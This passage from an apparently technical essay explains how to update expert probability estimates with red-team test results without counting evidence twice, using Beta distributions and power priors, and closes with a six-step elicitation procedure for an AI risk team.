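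The theorem applies to overlap with no change in the algebra. In the attack-step example, the extremes are Beta(3,13.67), with no update, and Beta(9,27.67), with a full update. If the first has a weight of one third and the second a weight of two thirds, the best compromise is Beta(7,23).

This justifies the form of the correction but not any particular value of w. The result also depends on how one measures divergence, and according to *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025), the standard choice is not robust to outliers. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) gives the exponent a probability distribution. An analyst could do the same with w, but should base the distribution on the register or on an experiment, because the test results contain almost no information about who had read them.

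Power priors also discount data for a different reason. Their exponent reflects how much the older data differ from the new situation, whereas w reflects what the experts have already used. Reznik derives a formula for the best exponent when the goal is to predict new data:

exponent = d / (2ND + d),

where N is the number of older observations, d is the number of unknown parameters, and D measures how much the two situations differ for each observation. Suppose that the true success rate is 30% in the tests and 20% for real attackers. D is then 0.028, and the best exponent for the 20 tests is about 0.47, so they are worth roughly nine observations of real attacks. Even an unlimited number of tests would be worth only about 18. Nobody knows the true rates in practice, but Reznik shows that the optimum is flat, so a rough idea of the difference is enough.

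Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how relevant the tests are. If the tests deserve half their full weight and the experts have already given them a third, the analyst should add the remaining sixth, which gives Beta(4,16), with a mean of 20%. If the tests deserve only a third, the experts weighed them correctly and their 18% should stand. If the tests deserve their full weight, the answer is 23.3%. The analyst can ask the experts how relevant the tests are before they see the results, as the MYPAN organizers did.

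### A procedure for an AI risk team

A team with a small panel and no time for an experiment can still follow most of these steps:

1. List every item of evidence in the register before contacting the experts, and choose which items to withhold. Unpublished results with clear counts are the best candidates.
2. Ask each expert in private what she has read and whether she has access to unpublished results or incident reports. Record the date of her answers.
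3. Describe the design of the withheld evaluation and ask how relevant it is to the quantity in the model. Then collect each expert's distribution before any group discussion. With a few dozen experts or more, randomly choose who sees one of the withheld items first.
4. Show everyone the withheld results and ask for their distributions again. Compare these with the formula's answer, and ask for reasons where the two differ.
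5. Update the first distributions with only the evidence they don't already include, at the weight its relevance justifies. If w is uncertain, calculate the result for 0, 1 and a best guess.
6. Save the original answers, the likelihood, the values of w and the final distribution, together with a list of all the evidence it includes. Start the next update from that distribution, and add only items that are missing from the list, even if they happened years earlier.
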